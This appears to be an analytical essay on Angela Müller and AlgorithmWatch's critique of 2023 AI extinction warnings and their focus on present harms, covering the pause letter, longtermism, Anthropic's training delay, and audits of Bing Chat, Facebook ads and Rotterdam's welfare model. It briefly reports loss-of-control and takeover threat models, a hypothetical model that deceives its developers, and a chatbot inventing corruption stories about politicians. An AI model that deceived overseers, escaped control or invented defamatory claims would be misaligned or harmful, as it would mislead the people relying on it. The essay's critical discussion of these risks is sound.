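# Angela Müller and AlgorithmWatch on AI extinction warnings and present-day harms

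## The 2023 warnings and AlgorithmWatch's answer

Angela Müller heads AlgorithmWatch CH, the Zurich-based Swiss arm of AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights and democracy. In the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, many researchers and executives warned that artificial intelligence might escape human control or even wipe out humanity. A risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future is called an existential risk. Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch's founder and executive director, rejected both these warnings and the best-known proposed remedy, a six-month halt in training the strongest systems. They argued that AI was already harming people and that legislators should deal with that harm instead of asking companies to hold back.

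At the time, Müller was head of policy and advocacy for AlgorithmWatch as a whole and head of its Swiss organisation. She still held the Swiss post in 2026, when she spoke at the annual conference on which the Schweizerische Menschenrechtsinstitution's *«Wir brauchen eine echte Kultur der Verantwortung»* is based. In an interview with Knobel (2024), *«Es geht nicht darum, Technologie zu verteufeln»*, she described the work as a mixture of investigation, legal analysis and campaigning. Her team looks into what algorithms do to people, checks whether the law protects them, and turns the results into recommendations for politicians. Before the Swiss federal elections of 2023, for instance, it found that AI chatbots in search engines gave some answers that were completely wrong. When Knobel asked whether society should stop using algorithmic systems, Müller said no, the point was not to demonise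 technology, let alone ban it.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The dispute began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the "pause letter"), the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023. The institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would jointly write safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

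The letter also contains a longer programme that newspaper readers could easily miss. The institute asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, a certification system, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

When Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the image-generator company Stability AI. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Most of the prominent signatories were academics, including the Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. A few researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind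 and Anthropic did not sign the letter, which would have required their companies to stop work.

They did sign the second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 and here called the extinction statement. It is a single sentence, and its core is that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent scientists in the field. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME, Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped to collect the signatures, counted more than 100 AI professors among the signatories and stressed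 that most signatories were academics with no job in the industry.

The sentence doesn't commit its signatories to any law, halt or deadline. The Center for AI Safety left these out deliberately because it wanted something short enough for people who disagreed about much else to sign. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence as well.

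### What AlgorithmWatch claimed

AlgorithmWatch answered the warnings in a statement on general-purpose AI, meaning AI, such as a large language model, that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The statement is undated, but AlgorithmWatch most likely wrote it between mid-April and the end of May 2023, before the extinction statement existed. In it, AlgorithmWatch endorsed *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI" (2023)*, a policy brief by Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna, Amba Kak and five other experts, which Hendrix (2023) covered on 13 April in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*. AlgorithmWatch also described the European Parliament as still working on its position on the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, and Parliament adopted that position in mid-June. AlgorithmWatch attacked the pause letter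 by name and never mentioned the extinction statement.

A non-exhaustive search of the German- and English-language press found no comment by Müller on the extinction statement itself. Her 2023 objection concerns the pause. In September 2026 she was the guest on Digitale Gesellschaft's *NP085 Studiogast Angela Müller, KI und Demokratie, Gesundheitsdossier-Verschlüsselung* (2026), a Swiss podcast episode whose hosts wanted to discuss what remains of the "AI doomsday panic".

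AlgorithmWatch first conceded that the new systems were a huge step forward. It thought it wrong to discredit them as gigantic calculators, because anyone who plays down their abilities also plays down their risks. It had in mind risks such as discrimination, breaches of privacy, cheaply produced disinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies. This separates AlgorithmWatch from critics who answered talk of extinction by denying that language models could do much. But it also makes the next claim harder to defend, because if the systems' abilities have just jumped, confidence that they will stay under control needs its own argument.

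AlgorithmWatch did not supply one. It declared warnings about the end of humanity to be "devoid of any foundation". In the same statement, Spielkamp was more careful and spoke of "extremely unrealistic risks", judging by everything known so far. If the warnings have no foundation, there is no reason to worry at all, whereas even a small probability of a very large disaster can justify precautions, as it does with nuclear reactors. The claim that the warnings had no foundation was too strong even in 2023. The pause letter's footnotes cite a body of work on loss of control, including Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which a critic may find unconvincing but can hardly dismiss as no foundation at all.

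The second has also aged badly. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote of "a real risk" that AI development could speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Employees can be wrong, and they have an interest in their work being seen as important, but a danger that so many of AI's builders consider real deserves more than a half-sentence dismissal. AlgorithmWatch itself had shifted by then. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September 2025 position paper by Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, it said it took long-term risks "seriously" along with present ones.

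AlgorithmWatch also attributed the warnings to a political strategy. Spielkamp made the accusation most sharply, saying that horror scenarios are "designed to distract us from the systems' dangerous impacts", which need attention at once. He added that they draw off attention and energy. This is the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or political will away from present harms. Spielkamp's version makes claims about both the effect of the warnings and the intention behind them. A later section examines whether evidence supports the claim about their effect. Spielkamp offered no evidence for the claim about intention and named nobody.

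The charge of deliberate distraction fits the pause letter poorly. A company that wanted to divert regulators from its products would hardly choose a text that calls for liability, new regulators and a stop to its own training runs, and the heads of the leading companies did not sign it. The letter also addresses present harms. Its first two questions concern propaganda and job losses, and its first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of language models co-written by Gebru, whose policy brief AlgorithmWatch endorsed. The charge is more plausible for the extinction statement, which the company heads did sign and which asked nothing specific of them, but on the most likely dating, Spielkamp had not seen that statement.

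Another reason AlgorithmWatch gave for not supporting the pause letter was that the scenarios stem from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. It also called the letter's proposals "utterly unsuitable" for containing the real risks, and Müller argued for this claim.

### Müller's objection to a voluntary pause

Müller argued that the damage had already begun. Microsoft, Google and Meta had invested billions in general-purpose AI, she said, and asking them to pause for six months would not protect the world from effects already under way. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause, agreed with her on the facts. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause did not imply a ban on using systems already on the market. An employer who was using a language model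 to sort job applications in April 2023 could have continued throughout the six months.

Müller's first point counts against the halt, but it gives no reason to call the rest of the letter unsuitable. Liability for harm and watermarking would apply to systems already in use, and the Future of Life Institute also wanted laboratories to refocus their research on making existing systems more accurate and transparent.

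She also argued that a break would itself do harm, because it would "reinforce a monopoly in defining what an 'ethical' AI system is". She did not explain how, but her reasoning seems to be roughly that somebody has to decide what the companies must fix before they resume. Where no law settles the question, the companies would decide it themselves, because they have the staff, the data and the access to the models. They could then claim good conduct after the break by a standard they had written.

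Of Müller's three points, this one holds up best against the letter, although the letter's call for outside audits partly answers it. The letter proposed protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", overseen by independent experts, but the laboratories were to help write them. An auditor can check whether a company follows a rule, but whoever drafts the rule has already decided whose interests it protects. Under this scheme, nobody represents the job applicant whom a program has rejected, and no parliament votes on the protocols.

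Her last point was that a pause of this kind would serve only the interests of private people "who are not democratically legitimized", above all their interest in profit. She wanted companies to stop avoiding responsibility for how people use their systems, and concluded that it was now up to policymakers to act. The letter made nearly the same complaint, saying that decisions about humanity's future "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies failed to act. A moratorium imposed by an elected government would have had the democratic mandate she found missing. Neither she nor AlgorithmWatch mentioned this part of the letter.

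The remaining disagreement is about who should act first. The Future of Life Institute appealed first to the companies and treated state action as a fallback. Müller wanted legislators to act first, and AlgorithmWatch hoped the AI Act, then a bill, would impose duties on both developers and the businesses that use their models. The order matters because a state that waits to see whether voluntary restraint works loses time, and the companies help to set the terms in the meantime.

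### A voluntary delay in practice

No major laboratory announced a halt in response to the letter. More than three years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

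Müller does not appear to have commented on this, but her 2023 argument applies to it quite directly. The delay concerned a model that did not yet exist and left those in use unchanged. Anthropic chose the standard, decided that it had not met it, and will decide when it has. Outsiders cannot easily check even whether the company is acting in good faith. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether this might be "safety-washing". Perhaps the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that somebody would surely blow the whistle on a sham. That may be so, but relying on a whistleblower is a weak substitute for the verifiable pause proposed in the letter.

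The effect also looks small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) modelled how far the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, which he thought slightly too low. The estimate is so much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's research and development continues while the training run is on hold. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimated that this would do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress.

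The pause letter asked every leading developer to stop for six months, with governments ready to enforce it. Anthropic postponed a single training run, so these figures are not a fair test of the letter's proposal. Amodei rejects the letter's central idea and considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The case shows how little one company achieves when it slows down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees had already explained that a company would seldom try because each is under intense competitive pressure not to. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a joint slowdown. Müller had objected in 2023 that companies lack the right to decide such things. The employees' argument that companies also lack the power to do so strengthens her conclusion with a reason she did not give.

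Anthropic's six-week delay weakens one part of her objection, that a pause would serve only private interests, first of all profit. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and if he is right, the delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage. A sceptic can reply that a reputation for caution is also worth money. Karpf (2026) had responded to Amodei's previous essay in September with *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be reconciled, and that he was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market flotation. The flotation went ahead less than two weeks before Amodei disclosed the delay. Karpf also argues more generally that outside monitors restrain banks only because the state can punish the banks, and that the monitors Anthropic invites in have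 no such power behind them.

Amodei now asks for legislation, including mandatory testing and a power for government to block dangerous models. Lifland supports that power despite "many huge problems" with it, because he trusts companies even less than government to weigh the risks of their own work. He also wants an early pause in AI research and an international agreement, since he thinks superintelligence, AI that exceeds humans in most domains, could be catastrophic. Häggström (2026), a mathematician who signed the 2023 pause letter, is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the AI race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and finds the offer of 14 days so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. Both men share Müller's distrust of voluntary restraint, but they hold it because they take seriously the danger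 that AlgorithmWatch had called baseless.

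## The 2025 argument against AGI and longtermism

By September 2025 AlgorithmWatch was arguing that such fears carry too much weight, rather than calling them baseless as it had before. It made this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper that Michele Loi wrote "with" Müller and Spielkamp. The paper argues against making AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level general abilities) the centre of debate. It also argues against longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

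Loi, Müller and Spielkamp agree in part with both schools of thought. They too want to consider long-term risks and to rely on evidence. They define longtermism by its strong form, in which far-future effects *dominate* decisions, but they accept the weaker form, calling the claim that future individuals matter "valid". Their three objections are to a way of reasoning about the future.

### Is AGI inevitable?

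Technological determinism is the belief that technology follows a fixed course which people cannot change. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that AGI should be treated as one outcome among many that policy can promote or prevent, but they think the AI debate slides into determinism by steps. Somebody gives AGI a probability, then people take its arrival for granted, and from that point it limits every other political choice. Citizens end up discussing how to align a superintelligence they assume is coming, instead of which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what constraints.

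Loi, Müller and Spielkamp fault optimists as much as pessimists. They quote Altman, who said in early 2025 that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI. Some optimists add that AI will help to develop fusion power and so take care of the environment. But fusion may come too late, or it may solve the energy problem without reducing the water consumption of data centres.

Müller has made a similar point in her own name. Heimann's *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»* quotes her as saying that no law of nature requires AI applications to come only from the big technology companies, and she wants public money for alternatives. In the podcast episode *DAT419 KI* (Steiger and Von Gunten, 2026), she describes AI as a product that a great many people and companies make money on, not a force of nature.

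Most people who warn of extinction could agree with that. A forecast can describe what will happen if nobody intervenes, and so give people a reason to intervene. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp offer one such conditional forecast as evidence of determinism. In it, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate that the cognitive work done by AI is growing more than twentyfold a year, and conclude that life can go on as usual only if the trends behind this growth stop. They leave open in that passage whether anyone should stop them. A footnote cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* as another example of determinism. This is a stranger choice, because Yudkowsky is demanding a shutdown and so evidently thinks one is possible.

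The same goes for the pause letter, since a request for a moratorium only makes sense if development can stop. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss the argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can still decide against a dangerous AI, the first being whether to build it at all. They see the letter as a practical application of this idea, though Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and so isn't a neutral reader.

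Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, are closer to AlgorithmWatch's view. They compared programmatic texts from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up, and DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded to study AI's harms to marginalised people. They call MIRI's text "explicitly fatalistic", even though the institute wants an international halt and sees a narrow window for one. They also find determinism in the other two texts. DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequality unless communities organise against it.

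This finding doesn't help AlgorithmWatch much. If "it will happen unless we act" counts as determinism, then so does a doctor's warning that an untreated infection will kill, and so do most warnings about algorithmic discrimination. A narrower definition, limited to the view that no action can change the outcome, would exclude both Yudkowsky and the pause letter.

Events in September 2026 fit the conditional reading, because people were trying to change the outcome, not merely adapt to it. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He used the forecast to argue for slowing down, as Veiga reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control*, industry insiders were demanding enforceable treaties and a worldwide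 licensing regime for superintelligence. Bolzern's *Schweizer KI-Professor zerpflückt die Weltuntergangs-Panik* (2026) mentions American politicians who wanted to ban it.

The objection does apply to some company heads. In his remark, Altman treats AGI as a matter of engineering, with no political decision left to make. Amodei wants to slow down but considers a pause infeasible because others would carry on, so he presents the obstacle to stopping as political rather than technological. He may be right, but the belief is convenient for someone in the race, and each company that acts on it makes it a little harder for the others to stop.

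### Guesses, measurements and a hospital

The second objection concerns expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp object first to the probabilities. People can measure how often a coin lands heads by tossing it many times, but they cannot do that with AGI. Researchers instead ask experts when they expect AGI or how dangerous they think it is, and the answers are personal judgements about something without precedent. Putting such a judgement into a formula as a percentage makes it look like a measurement. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that existential risk from AI has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases to count.

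They also object to what happens when one multiplies these numbers by the size of the future. Their definition of longtermism mentions building a hospital as the kind of present improvement that loses out, and one can work this through with invented figures. Suppose that a government can pay either for a hospital that saves 10,000 lives or for a policy that lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the policy saves 8,000 lives in expectation:

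8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

The hospital wins. Now count a trillion future people who will never live if humanity dies out:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000,000

The policy comes out a hundred times better than the hospital, although neither has changed. With a trillion people counted, the policy would still match the hospital if it cut the risk by only one in a hundred million.

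The example shows how strong the objection to this kind of reasoning is. Even if future people are left out, whether the policy beats the hospital depends on whether it cuts the risk by more than one in 800,000, and no expert can tell that figure from one in a million. Anyone who closed the hospital on such grounds would be relying on false precision. Many philosophers would also deny that people who never come to exist have lost anything, in which case the trillion should not be counted at all.

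But the objection has a limit, because a 1% risk of extinction could matter greatly even without counting future generations. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp multiply "even a 1% chance" across virtually infinite generations to illustrate how the future outweighs the present. If extinction came within the lifetimes of people now living, however, a 1% risk of it would mean 80 million expected deaths among them. A policy that lowered the risk only from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, as many as eighty of the hospitals would. Somebody who believes in a risk of that size can ignore longtermism and still put AI near the top of the list. Whether they are right to do so depends on whether 1% is a reasonable estimate and whether any policy can reduce it, and a critique of longtermism doesn't answer those questions.

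Anyone who has to decide cannot avoid making an estimate. A ministry that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if its probability were very low, or as if money couldn't reduce it, and it has no frequencies to support that either. AlgorithmWatch gave its own estimate in 2023, when Spielkamp called the risks extremely unrealistic. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp also describe expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, as ideally working with objective probabilities. That is only half right, because in the version Leonard Savage published in 1954, the probabilities are a person's own degrees of belief, so the theory can cover decisions for which no record of repeated trials exists.

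The paper's warning about how to use such figures still holds. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp mention a 2021 draft report that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Its author called such estimates "highly-unstable", and the three complain that the figure influences decisions anyway. That may be fine, as long as the decisions don't depend on the exact figure. If a precaution is worth taking at 0.5%, at 5% and at 10%, the instability matters little. AlgorithmWatch's position is similar, since it is open to borrowing quantitative methods and forecasts as long as justice and autonomy are still considered.

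### What the numbers leave out

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say it is an illusion that a programme to prevent human extinction takes no side in moral disputes. It seems neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but its calculations give enormous weight to trillions of future lives and almost none to dignity and justice. Dignity and justice get so little weight because nobody knows how to put figures on them, not because they matter less.

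This objection draws on an idea from Kant, that people's moral worth can't be added up to outweigh what we owe to someone now. It also draws on Robert Nozick, who treated rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* as side-constraints, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. On this view, the state may not imprison an innocent person even to prevent several other wrongful imprisonments.

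This is a good argument against violating rights today to slightly reduce the risk of extinction, for example by putting every programmer in the world under permanent surveillance. It applies less to the hospital case, because a government that funds one project and turns down another usually violates nobody's rights in Nozick's sense, and it still has to choose between them. Most disputes about AI priorities are similarly about where money and officials' time should go.

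A believer in rights can also fear extinction without relying on expected value. Eight billion people have a right not to be killed. A company that builds a system it thinks may kill them all exposes them to that danger without their consent, and the benefits do not excuse it, because under side-constraints a benefit to some does not justify wronging others. Expected value is the more permissive standard here. If AI were expected to cure enough diseases, accepting a 1% chance of extinction could maximize expected value for people now alive, but a strict defender of rights would refuse. Rights-based ethics does have trouble with small risks, since every driver imposes some danger on strangers and we do not ban driving. It needs a threshold above which a risk becomes a violation, and applying that threshold again requires a probability.

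The third objection shows that expected value is one moral view among several and that people who use it should admit this, but not that extinction would matter less under the other views.

### Can the two camps work together?

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp grant that work on today's accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they think this fails in practice as long as longtermists treat existential risk as categorically more important than present harm. Their reasons largely follow from the objections above: sums over infinite generations, a cost-benefit analysis with no room for human rights as principles, and a decision theory that makes it hard to see how speculative its inputs are. They also cite the money behind the long-term view, discussed in a later section. They say that because one framework "is designed to override the other", "genuine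 dialogue remains impossible" until the methods change.

If AlgorithmWatch proved that a welfare office's software discriminates against thousands of people, a longtermist who counts a trillion future people would give that harm much weight only if it also changed the odds of extinction. Better evidence of discrimination would not change the longtermist's conclusion, so it is fair to say that the two sides are not having a dialogue.

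However, this describes only strict longtermists. Someone who fears a 1% risk to people now alive counts in the same units as the hospital and has to compare the two. Swoboda and colleagues observe that many who warn of existential risk weigh present harms too. Even people who rank the dangers differently can want the same law. An outside audit may both protect a job applicant from a biased program and reveal a model that deceives its developers, and parliaments often pass bills whose supporters disagree about why they are good. AlgorithmWatch's own "rights-first" approach can also contain an override, because no amount of benefit is supposed to outweigh a side-constraint. If an override were enough to make dialogue impossible, AlgorithmWatch's approach could make it impossible too.

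Loi, Müller and Spielkamp declare this dialogue impossible, but elsewhere in the paper they take part in it. They suspect that formal methods favour dangers with short causal paths, which are easier to model, and they sketch a longer path in which human rights violations erode democracy, coordination fails as a result, and society ends up unable to deal with existential threats. They don't explain the links, but some of Müller's remarks from 2026 help. She said on Steiger and Von Gunten's podcast that a democratic society needs a common basis of facts, and that a flood of synthetic content is weakening it. In her interview with Heimann, she warned that the present information crisis must not become a crisis of democracy. Her argument can be extended. Voters who cannot agree on what is happening are unlikely to support a costly treaty on dangerous AI, and a government that lies to its citizens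 will find it hard to convince other states that it is complying with one.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp call this path to the collapse of civilisation "comparably plausible" to misaligned AI, and say that longtermists pay it far less attention. They concede that the suspected bias needs empirical research. The comparison needs it too, because it is a subjective probability of the kind they have just criticised, without even a survey to support it. Each added step also makes the path less likely. If each of the three steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the last would follow in only one case out of eight. The last step also does harm only if there is an existential threat to mishandle, so the path partly depends on misaligned AI and can't replace it in a list of dangers.

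The idea is still worth keeping, because it gives each camp a reason to care about the other's work. A longtermist who accepts it should want to fund independent courts and reliable news. MacAskill and Moorhouse already count AI-enabled autocracies among their "grand challenges", as acknowledged in a footnote to the paper. AlgorithmWatch, for its part, hopes to leave behind institutions that can face whatever the future brings, and those institutions will do better if somebody has studied what might happen. Swoboda and colleagues make this point against a related argument, that curbing human recklessness and folly would take care of existential risk, so AI takeover scenarios deserve few resources. They reply that we may have to study those scenarios to learn which human failings are dangerous.

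### What changed between 2023 and 2025

AlgorithmWatch now takes long-term risks seriously and rejects AGI only "as the sole focus". This is a considerable change from 2023, when it dismissed such risks, and the paper doesn't mention its earlier view. The new position is much easier to defend, partly because few people think AGI should be the sole focus. Even the extinction statement called for treating the risk as one global priority among others.

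AI companies test whether their models could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a footnote, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp call these tests "justified safety measures", but they criticise Anthropic and OpenAI for hiring so many people to work on "more speculative scenarios". Yet weapons of mass destruction are central to one of the two main routes to extinction that Swoboda and colleagues describe, accidents and misuse. The other is loss of control, in which AI itself pursues goals that clash with human interests. Terrorists have not yet started a pandemic with a chatbot's help, so nobody can measure how often this happens. If it is right to test for that danger anyway, the lack of past cases cannot be the reason for neglecting loss of control. AlgorithmWatch may still think that misuse is more likely, but to argue this it has to compare estimates of the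 two risks.

The paper's tone does not fully reflect the change in position. It still refers to "imagined catastrophes", and near the end it denies that humanity's survival of "an abstract future intelligence" is at stake. People do not usually talk this way about a risk they take seriously. Perhaps the three people who worked on the text did not all change their views to the same extent.

Müller's own view in 2026 is harder to establish. She appeared on the Netzpodcast of 27 September after a month of unusual alarm about AI. Chivers (2026) had reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Days later, the Swiss newspaper Blick ran an article by Bolzern with a headline about a Swiss professor picking the doomsday panic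 to pieces. In Digitale Gesellschaft's description of the episode, the hosts also use the word "panic". The description includes no answer from Müller, so one cannot conclude from it whether she thinks the alarm was exaggerated.

The closest thing to a current statement from Müller comes from a conference in Zurich in August, and Steiger and Von Gunten published her remarks two weeks before the Netzpodcast. When Steiger asked what occupied her most about AI at the moment, she said the huge concentration of power in a few companies probably frightened her more than the technology in the narrow sense, which she found rather fascinating. Her answer doesn't show how much the technology itself frightens her, and Steiger's question wasn't about whether AI might escape human control.

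## The harms they document and the laws they ask for

Besides warning about concentrated power, Müller and AlgorithmWatch document how specific systems have harmed people. In her 2024 interview with Knobel, Müller mentioned chatbots that misinformed voters, job advertisements that Facebook showed mostly to one sex, and a program in Rotterdam that marked single mothers as likely welfare cheats. None of these harms requires a very capable AI. They arose because a company or public authority used a system that the people affected could hardly inspect or challenge. Most of the laws Müller wants would make it easier for those people to inspect and challenge such systems.

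### Voters, job seekers and welfare recipients

For *Generative AI and elections* (2023), AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics questioned Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine that was later renamed Copilot, about the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, all held in October 2023. Political scientists and journalists helped devise questions that voters might type. Between late August and early October, automated browsers put 867 of these questions to the chatbot, some of them many times, and collected 5,759 answers. Thirteen people classified 1,374 of the answers. They found a factual error in 420 (31%), an evasion in 538 (39%) and neither in the other 416 (30%), so about half of the answers that did not evade the question contained an error.

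Microsoft's chatbot gave wrong election dates and named a retired politician as a leading candidate in Hesse. It also falsely claimed that a Swiss member of parliament had taken money from a lobby group financed by drug companies. In English, 52% of its answers were accurate, but only 19% were in French, an official language of Switzerland. After AlgorithmWatch reported some of the errors, Microsoft announced corrections, and answers about opinion polls improved. But when the researchers asked three more times about corruption allegations against politicians, the chatbot invented a story twice.

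These figures describe one product in 2023 and are weak evidence about today's chatbots. Some of the questions were also leading, since asking why there are corruption allegations against a politician implies that there are some. The researchers did not measure whether any voter believed a wrong answer, and AlgorithmWatch concedes in *Risks and Dangers Coming With AI* that misleading AI-generated content has so far "hardly influenced elections". The study documents a danger to voters but no damage to an election. It does give a good reason for placing duties on developers, because voters and slandered candidates could not fix the system themselves; only Microsoft and OpenAI, whose GPT-4 model Bing Chat used, could.

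AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* examines who gets to see job advertisements on Facebook and Google. The organisation bought advertisements in five countries for six occupations, including truck driver, nurse and software developer, and targeted them only by geographical area, which Facebook requires. In Germany, Facebook showed the truck-driving job to 4,864 men and 386 women, and a child-care job that ran at the same time to 6,456 women and 258 men. Facebook shows advertisements to the people it predicts are most likely to click. A further test in France, with varied wording and pictures, suggested that it relied mostly on the picture to identify them. On Google the differences were smaller and followed no consistent pattern.

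Facebook showed different jobs to men and women even when the jobs had identical requirements, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). Few women have a truck licence, which might explain who saw advertisements for truck drivers, but researchers at the University of Southern California compared jobs such as delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. Differences in qualifications cannot explain their result. Lawyers told AlgorithmWatch that such targeting is indirect discrimination, which European law already forbids. But a woman who drives trucks has no way to prove it, because she never learns about the advertisement that Facebook did not show her. Lawsuits by organisations and a lighter burden of proof would help her more than another ban.

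From 2017, Rotterdam used a program to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by how likely they were to be breaking the rules, and it investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients each year. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, which used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' comments on their appearance. To isolate the effect of sex, the journalists made two copies of the data, changed everyone's recorded sex to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. Mothers with money problems were almost three times as likely to be placed there as men with the opposite characteristics. Müller's phrase "single mothers" simplifies this a little, since being single had little effect on the score by itself.

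The journalists did not have the results of the investigations, so they could not tell whether some groups really broke the rules more often. There are other reasons to distrust the scores. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than picking people at random. Age affected the scores more than any other characteristic, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27. The city accepted that the model was biased and abandoned it. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, officials write in *Re-examining benefit recipients* that the model did not process age at all, which is hard to reconcile with what the journalists found.

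The city also stresses there that the model only chose whom to invite for an interview and that staff made every decision about benefits. But an investigation could include a search of someone's home, and small mistakes cost some people their benefits. Müller had anticipated this defence in a statement to the German parliament. In September 2022, EU governments were discussing whether to apply the strict rules only to systems whose output takes immediate effect or is the sole basis for a decision. Müller (2022), in *Sachverständigenstellungnahme*, objected that this would exempt harmful systems merely because a human was involved. She later told Knobel that people tend to follow a computer's recommendation anyway.

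### Müller's comparison with a judge

Knobel asked whether algorithms might decide better, since people are biased too. Müller granted that humans discriminate and that algorithms do not always do so. But a biased judge makes one or a few decisions a day, she said, while a program can make a great many in a short time. A court also documents who decided what, and the convicted person can appeal. Above all, a defendant can argue with a judge but not with a finished score. It therefore matters whether the procedure is legitimate, as well as whether the result is right.

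Her last point holds however accurate AI becomes. A better fraud model would flag fewer innocent people, but those it flagged would still need someone who listens to them and has the power to change the outcome. One biased program can harm thousands of people, but its scale also lets a tester measure the bias by running thousands of people through it twice, which is impossible with a judge. Outsiders need access to do this, and Lighthouse Reports took nearly two years to get it. Of the dozens of cities it had contacted, only Rotterdam gave it that much access. That difficulty is a strong argument for the audits and public registers Müller wants.

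Müller's comparison with a judge works best for decisions by the state, though, where people already have a right to a hearing. Recruiters usually reject applications without explaining why or hearing the applicant, so applicants usually lose neither protection when a program replaces the recruiter.

### Power over markets, opinion and politics

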